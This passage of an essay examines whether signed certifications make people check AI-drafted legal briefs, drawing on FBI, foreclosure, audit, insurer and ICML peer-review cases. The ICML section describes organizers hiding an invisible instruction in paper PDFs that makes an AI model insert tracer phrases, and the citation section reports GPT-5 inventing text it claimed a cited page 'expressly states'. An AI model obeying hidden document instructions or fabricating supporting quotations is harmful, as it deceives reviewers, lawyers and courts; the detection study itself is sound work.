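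The emissions experiment suggests which errors a certificate might help with. Workers usually noticed a figure that wasn't in the table, which is comparable to a nonexistent case in a legal brief. They usually missed errors they could catch only by understanding the accounting rules. The closest equivalent in a brief is a real case that doesn't support the argument. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

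Beck and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful. They offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it had no meaningful effect. The average worker could expect to gain only about 7.5 pence on top of £1.95 for the task, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to the threat of losing a law license. It is more relevant to the penalties of the late 1980s, which were also small on average and hard to predict.

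Requiring corrections had a clearer effect. Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Lawyers face a stronger form of the same disincentive. A lawyer who discovers a fake case an hour before the deadline has to find a real one or rewrite the argument, but could have filed on time by not checking. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had little time.

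The worker's attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance in this experiment. Skeptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. If the same is true of lawyers, who reviews a brief may matter more than whether they sign for it.

Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers could compare the note with what the doctor had said, whereas the physicians in Biro's experiment had to notice errors or omissions in a plausible message. *For the record* adds that omissions are especially hard to spot. This is a problem for any certificate about a document's contents, because a lawyer can verify every citation in a brief without learning that the AI left out the leading case against the client.

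Hiding the AI's answer might make people less dependent on it, but it might also make them do worse when the AI is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's top two answers did 17.4 percentage points better than unaided people when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the difference was only 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. Another group got help with parts of each question but never saw the AI's answer. They showed less sign of overreliance, but when the AI was right they did 25.1 points worse than the first group and also worse than the unaided people. A lawyer reviewing a finished brief has already seen the AI's answer, so a certificate at that stage can't prevent its influence.

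### A signature after the work is finished

Most AI certificates accompany a completed filing, so lawyers may already have decided that the brief is good by the time they sign. According to accountability research, this is a poor time to remind them that they are responsible. Some will go back and look up the cases, but others will reassure themselves that the draft looked fine, then sign.

The failed replications of Shu's study don't contradict this. They tested whether people lie about something they already know, and the position of the signature doesn't seem to affect that. Checking takes time, so it matters when the lawyer learns that they will have to sign. A lawyer who knows from the start that they will have to vouch for every case may open each one as it goes into the draft, even if they sign at the end, provided they remember the rule. A lawyer who signs such certificates every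 week might make checking a habit, or might come to sign without reading.

Reminding people of their responsibility may not make them more careful, even when the reminder comes early. In an experiment with an AI-based decision-support dashboard, participants who were told about possible system errors checked the information more thoroughly, but those who were told about their own responsibility did not. If reviewers of legal work respond the same way, a certificate that describes how AI citations go wrong should help more than one that only states who is responsible.

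No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some reviewers of AI output to sign a statement that they had checked it, then counted the errors each group missed. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could give lawyers an AI-written brief containing a fake case and tell one group at the start that they would have to certify the citations. A second group would learn of the certificate only at the end, and a third would never see one. If a third of the lawyers caught the fake without a certificate, as roughly happened with the physicians' errors, and half caught it with one, about 133 lawyers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than the 47,000 filings per group needed to study false citations in court, because every brief in the experiment would contain an error.

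Lawyers who know researchers are watching might check more carefully than usual, which would make a certificate look less useful than it is. Godlee and colleagues addressed this problem by including some anonymous reviewers who didn't know they were in a study, and found no significant differences between any of the groups.

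## What did audits find when other signed reviews were checked?

In several other fields, people signed for reviews without knowing that anyone would later compare the signature with the work. Audits of those reviews therefore aren't skewed by volunteers taking extra care in front of researchers. They also don't rely on what people remember, as the surveys of lawyers and judges about Rule 11 did. But audits usually follow a scandal, so the failures they find may be worse than the norm.

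### The FBI's accuracy form

When the FBI wants to secretly wiretap or search a suspected spy or terrorist, it applies to a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Only the government appears before the judge, and the target generally cannot challenge the order. The application therefore has no opponent to check its facts, unlike the filing in *Mata*, which Avianca's lawyers checked. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. In April 2001 the FBI introduced the Woods Procedures to make every application "scrupulously accurate."

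Few attestations require more than the one in these procedures. The agent in charge of the case must compile a file with a document to support every factual statement in the application. The agent then signs a form affirming "the accuracy of each and every factual assertion" and that the file contains the evidence. The agent's supervisor signs the same form to confirm that they reviewed the file and found support for every fact.

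In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported serious errors in four applications to monitor one American. To check whether these were unusual, auditors visited eight FBI field offices in early 2020 and selected 29 applications from more than 700. Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI couldn't find the original files for four applications, and for three of those it didn't know whether anyone had ever compiled one. In each of the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted, didn't clearly support or didn't cover at all. These 25 applications averaged about 20 problems each, and the worst had about 65.

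Many of these were gaps in the file rather than false statements. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the FBI's lawyers searched its other records for evidence, and the Justice Department then told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the applications. For another 209 statements, the FBI found support elsewhere that the file did not adequately provide.

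The department considered four of the errors material, meaning relevant to whether the court should allow the surveillance, and concluded that none had undermined the court's decisions. One of the four applications included the target's stated support for an organization but left out evidence that the target had expressed it to provoke law enforcement. The other 205 errors included 38 typographical errors, 42 wrong dates, and a claim that a target had been returning from a country of concern, when the document in the file put the trip on a different continent. The department, which had submitted the applications, decided which errors mattered, and the auditors made no judgment of their own.

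Mistakes in almost every application don't prove that agents signed without looking, because each application contains so many facts. The first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, or about 190 each, and the FBI flagged 64 of those statements (2.4%). If every statement had an independent 2.4% chance of being wrong, only about one application in 100 would be free of errors. An agent could therefore check nearly everything properly and still sign a false form.

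The missing files are stronger evidence of that, because the FBI required both signatures before it filed an application. In a later inventory of more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 files, about 2.6%, were missing or incomplete. At that rate, a random sample of 29 would contain four or more such files less than 1% of the time. Either the auditors happened to choose unusually bad cases or the inventory, which relied on reports from the field offices, missed some. DOJ OIG treated 183 as a minimum.

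The auditors could test an agent's work by comparing the file with the application. They couldn't test the supervisors' reviews this way, because those reviews generally left no trace except a signature, which didn't show whether the supervisor had even opened the file. The auditors could say only that more than 400 problems the supervisors hadn't caught raised serious questions about their reviews.

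The auditors also found problems with renewals. An order lasts up to 90 days, and to renew it an agent must verify every old fact again. Some agents told the auditors that they checked only the new facts, because they had verified the rest for the first application. In one case, errors from the first application reappeared in every renewal. Lawyers who reuse passages from their old briefs could easily fail to recheck them too.

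Agents also had little reason to fear a later check. FBI and Justice Department lawyers reviewed some applications after the court had approved them, but only 42 at the eight offices in five years, or at most 6%. They told each office in advance which applications they would review, so agents could gather any missing documents first. Even so, the lawyers found about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications. FBI headquarters did not use these results to assess the people responsible or to look for patterns.

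The department has since decided to stop giving advance notice, and its lawyers have begun looking for important facts that agents left out. The Woods Procedures were never designed to catch such omissions. The FBI also changed who swears to the application before the court. It is now usually the case agent, but until July 2021 it was a headquarters manager who typically had no detailed knowledge of the case and relied on the signed form.

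### Four hundred affidavits a day

In US foreclosures, some employees signed far more documents than they could read. A lender that goes to court to take a home usually submits an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the debt. In 2010, reporters revealed that employees of large mortgage companies were signing these affidavits in bulk without reading them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

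That October the inspector general of the US housing department began reviewing the five largest companies that serviced government-insured mortgages (Anderson, 2012, *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews*). One Ally Financial employee routinely signed 400 affidavits a day, or one every 72 seconds of an eight-hour day, without reviewing the supporting documents, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reports that a Bank of America manager signed 67,908 documents in two years, or more than 130 every working day. Supervisors at JPMorgan Chase admitted that they routinely certified personal knowledge of documents without looking at the sources.

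The auditors also examined 36 of JPMorgan's foreclosure cases. American Banker reports that they found records of the amount owed in only four, and that three of those amounts were inaccurate. Four cases are too few to estimate how often the bank got the amount wrong. The other 32 are the bigger problem, because even a conscientious employee could not have verified the debt without a record of it.

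The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators examined about 2,800 more foreclosure files across the industry. They required each company to hire an independent firm to identify borrowers who had suffered financial harm.

### New York makes the lawyers sign

In response to robo-signing, New York's courts began requiring the lender's lawyer to file a signed affirmation in every residential foreclosure on October 20, 2010. The form, included in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2010), required the lawyer to give the name and title of a representative of the lender and the date they communicated. The lawyer had to affirm that this person had personally reviewed the records and confirmed that the court papers were accurate. The lawyer also had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge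 the papers were "complete and accurate in all relevant respects," based on the representative's answers, the lawyer's own inspection of the papers and "other diligent inquiry."

The affirmation resembled Rule 11 but also contained details a judge could check by phoning the person named. But the lawyer still depended on someone at the bank, and an employee who had sworn to reading a file they never opened could tell the lawyer the same thing.

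Average monthly foreclosure filings fell at once from 3,500 to 775, a 78% drop, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *2011 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2011). The court system's *All Foreclosure Filing Trends* (2014) shows a smaller but still very large drop in annual filings, followed by a recovery.

| Year | Foreclosure filings in New York State |
|---|---|
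| 2009 | 47,823 |
| 2010 | 47,024 |
| 2011 | 16,772 |
| 2012 | 25,411 |
| 2013 | 46,696 |

The affirmation probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because several large mortgage companies had also paused foreclosure sales that autumn to review their own procedures. But court officials thought banks were having trouble complying with the new requirement, and the lenders' behavior supports this.

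In new cases, the lawyer had to file the affirmation when the lender asked the court to assign a judge, which came after the lawsuit was filed. Many lenders sued and then never took that step. The New York State Unified Court System's *2012 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2012) puts the number of these dormant cases at about 6,000 in Brooklyn and Queens alone. Officials called them the "shadow inventory" and said the best explanation was that the lenders could not comply. Because these cases were not yet before the court, they may account for at least part of the drop in filings.

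The delay hurt some of the homeowners the affirmation was supposed to protect. New York requires a settlement conference, at which homeowners can negotiate a cheaper loan, but courts scheduled it only after the lender had asked for a judge. MFY Legal Services' *Homeowners Denied Access to Settlement Conferences May Lose Their Homes* (2012) reported that 43% of a sample of Brooklyn and Queens cases from November 2010 and March 2011 were still dormant in May 2012. NYRL (2014) wrote that homeowners' unpaid debts kept growing in the meantime, which made their loans harder to modify. Both groups were advocating for homeowners, but the court officials also considered the dormant cases a serious problem.

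In June 2012 the courts began calling in these cases without waiting for the lender. By the autumn of 2013, courts in New York City had identified more than 7,500, and lenders had moved forward with just over 800 of them, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *2013 Report of the Chief Administrator of the Courts* (2013). Since August 30, 2013, state law has required the lender's lawyer to file a certificate at the start of the lawsuit.

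By then filings had almost returned to their old level. Officials took this as a sign that banks had become better at meeting the requirement. The banks may have repaired their records, or their lawyers may have become used to signing the form. Nobody seems to have compared the debts claimed before and after 2010 with the underlying loan records, which would have shown whether the papers became more accurate.

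The totals don't show whether lenders corrected their cases or only postponed them. If filings had stayed at the level of 2009 and 2010, New York would have had about 95,000 in the next two years, but it had about 42,000. If lenders had only postponed the other 53,000, filings should eventually have risen well above the old level. They had not by the end of 2013, although they were 39% higher in the first three court terms of 2014 than a year earlier. Some homeowners may also have caught up on their payments or sold their homes. The affirmation clearly delayed thousands of cases, but there is no good estimate of how many it led lenders to correct.

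Still, New York's experience is the best evidence so far that a signature can change what professionals do. For two years, many lawyers apparently did not sign the affirmation as carelessly as bank employees had signed affidavits.

### Naming the auditor

New York made one lawyer personally answerable for facts that a bank had assembled. Regulators have tried something similar with the accountants who audit companies. The lead accountant on an audit, called the engagement partner, traditionally signed the report in the firm's name. Since 2009, partners in the United Kingdom have also had to sign in their own names. The United States has a weaker rule. Since 2017, audit firms there have had to name the partner in a separate form, but the partner does not have to sign the report personally.

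In 2013, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared audits from before and after the British rule took effect. Afterward, they found fewer signs that companies were manipulating their profits, such as unusual accounting adjustments or earnings that just cleared a threshold. Auditors also qualified their approval of the accounts more often. Audit fees rose too, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted more money for the personal risk.

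In 2019 Lauren Cunningham and colleagues studied the American rule and found no consistent improvement in audit quality that they could attribute to it. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change after the rule with the change in a comparison group over the same period, which helps to remove trends that would have occurred anyway.

The different rules could explain the different results. A British partner has to sign before the company can publish the report, so the partner has a chance to reconsider. American firms can file their form weeks after the report, when the work is over. American partners also already faced inspections by a national regulator that knew who they were, so publishing their names may have added little.

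Another possible explanation for the British result is that the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had good reason to be more cautious whatever they signed. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the two causes. The American study is better at excluding such trends, but the British one examined something closer to an attestation, so neither result is a reason to dismiss the other. Both studies inferred audit quality from companies' published accounts. Unlike the FBI's auditors, the researchers did not open the files to see what the signers had checked.

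### Denials in 1.2 seconds

The most extreme allegation about a signed review came from the news organization ProPublica in 2023. It reported that software at Cigna, a large American health insurer, flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then reportedly signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to ProPublica, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

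Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software matched codes and did not use AI, and that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

The reporting on Cigna relied on company documents and former employees, and it included no independent check of how many denials were wrong. Cigna's reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that patients went without treatment, although some of them may have had to pay the bill. It does little to defend the signatures, because a doctor had nothing to add to claims that could be decided by matching codes, and could not have exercised medical judgment on the others in 1.2 seconds.

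### Reviewers who promised not to use AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested a promise about AI directly. In 2026 the conference received 24,661 submissions, and researchers reviewed them and recommended which to accept. The organizers assigned each reviewer of its main research papers to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML's *LLM Policy* lists respect for authors who don't want their papers fed to AI among the organizers' aims.

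The organizers put reviewers under the ban only if they had chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers checked whether these reviewers kept their word. In the PDF of each paper, they hid an instruction that a person would not see but that would tell an AI model to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, searched the reviews for them, and had a person check every match. They calculated a one in 10,000 chance that the method would wrongly flag even one review.

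The trap could catch only careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review with little editing. It was also publicly known for almost the whole review period. Even so, the organizers caught 506 reviewers who had broken the ban in 795 reviews. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The conference had required 398 of the 506 to review because they were submitting papers, and the organizers rejected 497 papers linked to them.

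The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of those written under the ban, but the true rate of violations was probably much higher. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process had ended. Of the 732 who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using AI. The survey excluded reviewers the organizers had already caught, and some others may not have admitted it even anonymously.

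About 63% of reviewers, or nearly 11,000 people, were under the ban. If the survey respondents were typical, roughly 2,300 of these reviewers broke the ban without getting caught, in addition to the 506 who were caught. The trap would then have caught a little under one in five of those who broke the ban. Many of the rest may have used AI only to polish their sentences, which the trap was not designed to detect.

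Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, software designed to detect AI-generated text. Some reviewers who had accepted either policy, a ban on AI or limited use, were randomly assigned to one, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the ban. Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the group under the ban and 35.4% in the group allowed limited use. The ban therefore seems to have kept some people from using AI, but about half of the reviews written under it still looked at least partly AI-generated. Pangram makes mistakes, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than either percentage.

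Unlike the laboratory experiments on honesty oaths, this test carried real penalties. But it compared a ban with a permissive policy and did not test whether signing a promise made a difference. Reviewers agreed to their policy before they started and saw reminders on every paper, but did not have to certify afterwards that they had complied.

An even larger share of reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5%, reported at least one prohibited use, such as asking AI for criticisms of the paper or having it draft part of the review. People who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or a lack of time, or said they hadn't known where the limit was. Of all the reviewers who had used AI, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but no one checked whether this was true.

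The choice of policy had almost no effect on papers' scores or on which papers the conference accepted, so reviewers who broke their promise did not necessarily write bad reviews. But authors who asked for reviews without AI often did not get them.

### Time, wording, audits and penalties

The signers in these cases worked under very different conditions.

| Signers | Time available | What they vouched for | Chance of a later check | Consequence of careless signing |
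|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI agents and supervisors | Limited by other urgent work | Every fact has support in the file | At most 6%, with advance notice | Apparently little |
| Bank employees, before the scandal | 72 seconds at Ally's fastest reported pace | Personal knowledge of the debt | Low | Apparently little |
| New York foreclosure lawyers | Could put off signing | A named person had confirmed the papers | Unknown | Possible perjury charge or professional discipline |
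| UK audit partners | Usually weeks | A professional opinion on the accounts | Regulators inspect some audits | Damage to reputation, possible fine |
| Cigna doctors, as alleged | 1.2 seconds on average | The denial of a claim | Mainly if a patient appealed | Unknown |
| ICML reviewers under the ban | Weeks, but with a heavy workload | No use of AI | A trap in every paper, which caught perhaps one in five | Deleted reviews, rejection of their own papers |

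Time is the easiest of the four to interpret. Nobody can verify a debt in 72 seconds if the file contains no record of it, no matter what they swear to or what the penalty is for lying. But having enough time doesn't guarantee a review. ICML's reviewers had weeks and often used AI anyway, partly because they had so many papers to read.

Specific wording helped less than the experiments on oaths might suggest. The FBI's form was specific, but it covered so many facts that a truthful signature was nearly impossible, and agents may have stopped taking it literally. The wording helped the auditors more than the signers. Because the form required a document for every fact, auditors could count the facts without one, whereas an audit partner's opinion is much harder to prove false.

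The cases are weaker evidence about audits and penalties, because no two of them differ only in those respects. At the FBI, checks were unlikely and there were almost no personal consequences, and the results were poor. At ICML, checks were much more likely and the consequences much greater, yet many reviewers still broke the ban. One possible reason is that they could easily tell which uses of AI the trap would miss. For example, someone who copied a few paragraphs into a chatbot for polishing was very unlikely to be caught.

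New York's foreclosure lawyers changed their behavior the most. They faced a severe penalty for a false affirmation, and they could easily avoid signing because a lender could leave a lawsuit dormant for months. An FBI agent who refused to sign would have held up an investigation. Similarly, a lawyer with a brief due at midnight could miss the deadline by refusing to sign an AI certificate, and so has a much stronger reason than the foreclosure lawyers had to sign without checking that the citations are real.

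## What would make a signed review more likely to be a real one?

A lawyer with a brief due at midnight can spend hours checking it before signing a certificate, or can sign without checking. A simple model helps show what would make the check worth the lawyer's time.

### When does checking pay?

Suppose the lawyer cares only about money. Let c be the cost of checking, p the chance that the brief contains an error, q the chance that someone exposes the error, and L the lawyer's loss if that happens. If the check would catch any error, it pays only when

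p × q × L > c

Suppose a lawyer's brief has 20 citations, and checking them takes two and a half hours at $300 an hour, or $750. There is a 10% chance of an error, a 50% chance that an error would be exposed, and a $5,000 loss if it is. Skipping the check then costs $250 on average, so the lawyer signs without checking. If exposure were certain and the loss were $10,000, skipping would cost $1,000 on average, and the lawyer would check.

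| Change to the example | Average cost of skipping | Cost of checking | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 | $750 | No |
| Exposure becomes certain | $500 | $750 | No |
| Loss rises to $10,000 | $500 | $750 | No |
| Certain exposure and a $10,000 loss | $1,000 | $750 | Yes |
| The same, but only 1% of briefs contain an error | $100 | $750 | No |
| A tool makes checking much cheaper | $250 | $50 | Yes |

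With these numbers, doubling either the chance of exposure or the penalty isn't enough to make the check worthwhile, but a cheap enough check is worthwhile under the original penalty. A self-interested lawyer has less reason to look for errors when they are rare, so this problem will grow as AI improves. In the 1% row, the loss would have to exceed $75,000 to justify the check, even if exposure were certain.

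The lawyer's calculation also leaves out what an error costs other people. Rodriguez describes an Oklahoma case, *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, in which one side's papers contained 28 false or misleading citations and the other side spent $23,495.90 dealing with them. If an error is 10% likely and costs everyone else that much, a $750 check prevents about $2,350 of harm on average, so it is worth doing even when the lawyer would lose money on it.

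Real checks also miss errors. A check that catches only a quarter of subtle errors avoids a quarter of the loss they would have caused. In the case where exposure is certain and the loss is $10,000, skipping such a check would cost $250 rather than $1,000.

Many lawyers check their citations even when the model implies that checking isn't worthwhile, because they take pride in their work or would be ashamed to mislead a judge. Reputation could count as part of L, but nobody can reliably estimate its monetary value. Billing also matters, because a lawyer whose client pays by the hour may lose nothing by checking, whereas one working for a fixed fee isn't paid for the extra time.

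The most important factor left out is ignorance of what the tool does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for State Farm whose AI research led to nonexistent authorities in eight court filings. She said she had believed that the AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. If someone thinks the chance of an error is zero, p × q × L is zero for them however large the penalty. Explaining what the tool does would therefore help this lawyer more than a larger fine.

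### Copies and links

Some proposals would make lawyers produce evidence of a check instead of promising that they did one. In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), Ryan Walter proposes that every lawyer file an "authentication folder" containing a copy of each cited case. The court's electronic filing system would compare the folder with the brief's citations and reject the brief if a case was missing. In the model, this raises q for nonexistent cases, and the check happens before a judge or opponent spends time on them.

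A hallucinated case might pass this test, although Walter writes that it never could because it has no text. ChatGPT wrote excerpts of its fake cases for the lawyers in *Mata*, and software that only matched names and numbers might have accepted them. To catch such fakes, a court would have to compare the copies with a trusted database, but a court with such a database could look up most citations without any copies.

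Copies would still be useful to readers, because a judge could open the cited page at once and software could search it for a quotation. Walter answers the objection about burden by saying that lawyers can save each case as they read it, without advanced research tools. This seems right for most lawyers, but less so for people who rely on free sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, looked up 27,949 citations from federal appellate briefs in CourtListener, a large free database of court opinions, and couldn't find 2,854 of them (about 10%). Someone without a subscription might have trouble getting a copy of a real case.

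A lighter version would require links, as National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes. Under its "Hyperlink Rule," every citation in an electronic filing must link to an official source or a reputable database. The article dismisses AI certificates because they "change paperwork, not practice." With the link requirement, a lawyer who tries to cite a hallucinated case will find nothing to link to. New York's Commercial Division adopted a similar rule in 2020, when it began requiring links to documents on its own docket and let judges require links to cases and statutes as well.

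Linking to a case adds little work for a lawyer who has already opened it, and it saves time for everyone who reads the brief. But the model rule exempts self-represented litigants, who file most of the false citations that courts report. It also excuses a lawyer who certifies in good faith that an authority "is not reasonably available in electronic form." A hallucinated case isn't available either, so a careless lawyer could mistake a failed search for a gap in the database, though the judge would still know from the certification which citation to look up first.

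The article concedes that links won't stop lawyers from mischaracterizing real cases. Neither proposal comes with a test of whether it works. Some New York judges require links to cases and others don't, so researchers could start by comparing the briefs filed before each group.

### Automated checks

Software could check a brief for errors before it reaches the judge. Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a benchmark to test how well AI does this. They took 1,000 short passages from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of court decisions, most of them wrong. They then let AI systems search legal databases and the web for evidence about each citation.

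In their first summary, Liu and colleagues reported that the best system, built on GPT-5, caught every nonexistent case but only 18.2% of wrong page references. The full paper has newer results for a GPT-5 system.

| Type of error | Caught, first summary | Caught, full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | Over 80% |
| Case name that doesn't match the citation | 97.1% | Over 80% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% | 95.2% |
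| Misrepresented holding | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on page references largely to missing data. About a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Page numbers often appear only in commercial databases.

The systems also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages that the GPT-5 system flagged were wrong. The figure for Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was 76.1%, but it caught only 62.8% of the errors. A lawyer reviewing a draft might prefer the GPT-5 system, since checking a false alarm takes a few minutes. A court that automatically rejected flagged briefs would need far fewer false alarms than either system produced.

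Even a check for nonexistent cases can flag real ones. Of the 132 correct citations in the test that CourtListener's lookup didn't find, GPT-5 flagged 25% as false and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. A court could handle this by requiring a copy of a case only when the software can't find it. Most filers would then have nothing extra to do, and someone could still cite an obscure but real case.

The researchers suggest that courts use software to screen papers at or before filing, which would almost certainly expose citations to nonexistent cases. Lawyers could run the same software themselves, reducing the time needed to check citations. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that maintains CourtListener. If looking up all 20 citations in a filing takes ten minutes instead of an hour or more,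 even a lawyer who expects a small penalty has good reason to do it.

The tests used short passages with a median of two citations, and the GPT-5 system still ran out of its 30 permitted steps in 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. But the system also found more than ten genuine mistakes in the old briefs, such as a citation to volume 216 of a case reporter instead of volume 276, so software like this could improve filings that no AI helped to write.

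### What is left for the signer?

After software confirms that a case exists, someone still has to decide whether it supports the argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested how well AI can do this. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either substituted a different case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. Verma gave these models the cited page, which the Princeton systems had to find.

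The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the substitute was an unrelated case, and 74% to 93% when it was another case cited nearby in the same opinion. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. Missing data can't explain the errors they didn't catch.

In one example, a passage quoted a rule about judging statements in context, but the cited page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a sentence that it said was on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. A false explanation like this is worse than none, because a hurried lawyer may find it convincing. When the passage in a missed error contained a quotation, the quoted words were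 missing from the cited page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have helped.

Stricter instructions made the models catch more errors but also reject more good citations. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's detection of wrong pages in court opinions rose from 59.8% to 73.2%, while its false alarms rose from 13.1% to 19.5% of valid citations. If ten citations in 1,000 pointed to the wrong page, the model under the original instructions would catch about six of them and wrongly flag about 130 of the other 990. A lawyer who had to investigate 136 warnings to find six errors might soon stop reading the warnings.

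Newer models probably do better than the ones Verma and the Princeton group tested. Still, the tests suggest that software will take over the easiest part of the review first. Finding the remaining errors requires reading the case, so they take signers longer to find and opponents are less likely to expose them. In the model, c is high and q is low for these errors, so a self-interested signer has the least reason to look for them.

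The signer also has to look for missing authorities and check whether the cited cases are still good law, which CourtListener doesn't show. Hicks says AI's mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client, and these can appear in a brief with perfect citations.

A certificate should therefore cover the work that software can't do. But even experts don't always agree whether a case supports an argument. In a small check of Verma's data, all three legal analysts agreed on nine of ten citations from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. A lawyer can more safely sign "I read the cited pages of every case" than a statement that every case supports the argument.

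### Random audits

A court could also select filings at random and have a clerk read the cited cases. No court seems to have tested this, but under the model, a small number of audits probably wouldn't change much. If other people already expose half of all errors, auditing one filing in 20 raises q from 50% to 52.5% and the average cost of skipping a check from $250 to $262.50.

Audits matter more for errors that usually go unnoticed. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, the same audits nearly double it, to 9.75%. But skipping the check would still cost only about $49 on average. If each audit costs the court $750, the program would cost $37.50 per filing, which is hard to justify by deterrence alone.

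Courts could get more from audits by targeting them. Applications that no opponent sees are good candidates, as the problems with the FBI's surveillance applications showed. So are the next ten filings of a lawyer who has already submitted a false citation. The court would almost certainly catch another false citation in those filings, and would have to read only a few extra papers. It would still need some random, unannounced audits to learn how common errors are among everyone else.

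### Larger and more predictable penalties

Rodriguez would amend Rule 11 to strengthen its penalties. He relies on the theory that punishment deters best when it is certain, severe and swift. He first wants the advisory committee to explain what a reasonable inquiry into AI output requires. At a minimum, lawyers would have to confirm that every authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and review the AI's arguments for logic, clarity and merit. They could not delegate these duties to a colleague or a machine.

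He would also apply the same objective test whether a judge or an opponent starts the sanctions process. At present, whether a careless lawyer is punished can depend on the court. Within a week in August 2025, judges in New York and Louisiana each ruled on a lawyer who had cited three nonexistent cases. The New York judge found no bad faith and imposed no sanction, while the Louisiana judge fined the lawyer $1,000. An objective test would make a penalty more likely in New York. Its effect elsewhere is less clear, because Rodriguez thinks most federal appeals courts already use one, whereas Gunder thought most required something close to contempt.

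His third change would remove the safe harbor for papers containing "non-existent legal authorities." An opponent could file a sanctions motion immediately, with a sworn statement describing the search for the missing cases. Withdrawing the paper would no longer prevent a sanction, but the judge could consider it when choosing one. Rodriguez points out that under the present rule, an honest opponent can't recover the cost of finding a fake case if the other lawyer withdraws it within the 21 days.

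The wording needs work because Rodriguez's explanatory note says the change covers false quotations and "other false representations of law," but the rule itself mentions only nonexistent authorities. The narrower version is safer, since people can settle quickly whether a case exists but can argue at length about whether a lawyer has misrepresented one. Removing the safe harbor for alleged misrepresentations could bring back some of the disputes that the 1993 amendments reduced and discourage lawyers from offering bold but honest readings of the law.

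Finally, Rodriguez would let judges award the opponent's legal fees on their own initiative. The current text allows this only on a party's motion, though some judges have awarded fees without one. The change could greatly increase the loss, L. Eight fee awards in his list of AI cases range from $1,485 to $85,567.75, with a median of about $5,700. Adding the median to the $5,000 loss in the example raises the average cost of skipping the check from $250 to about $540, still less than the cost of checking. An award the size of the one in *Mattox* would raise it to about $1,420, making checking cheaper than skipping.

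Fee awards have another advantage: they make the lawyer pay for some of the harm to others. But their size depends on how much work the opponent did, so a lawyer can't easily predict it. In the model this doesn't matter, because a sure loss of $5,000 has the same effect as an even chance of losing $10,000 or nothing, but real lawyers may count on drawing a lenient judge. A published minimum penalty for each nonexistent case cited would stop them from counting on leniency, and judges could still impose more for lying about it.

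### Leniency for prompt correction

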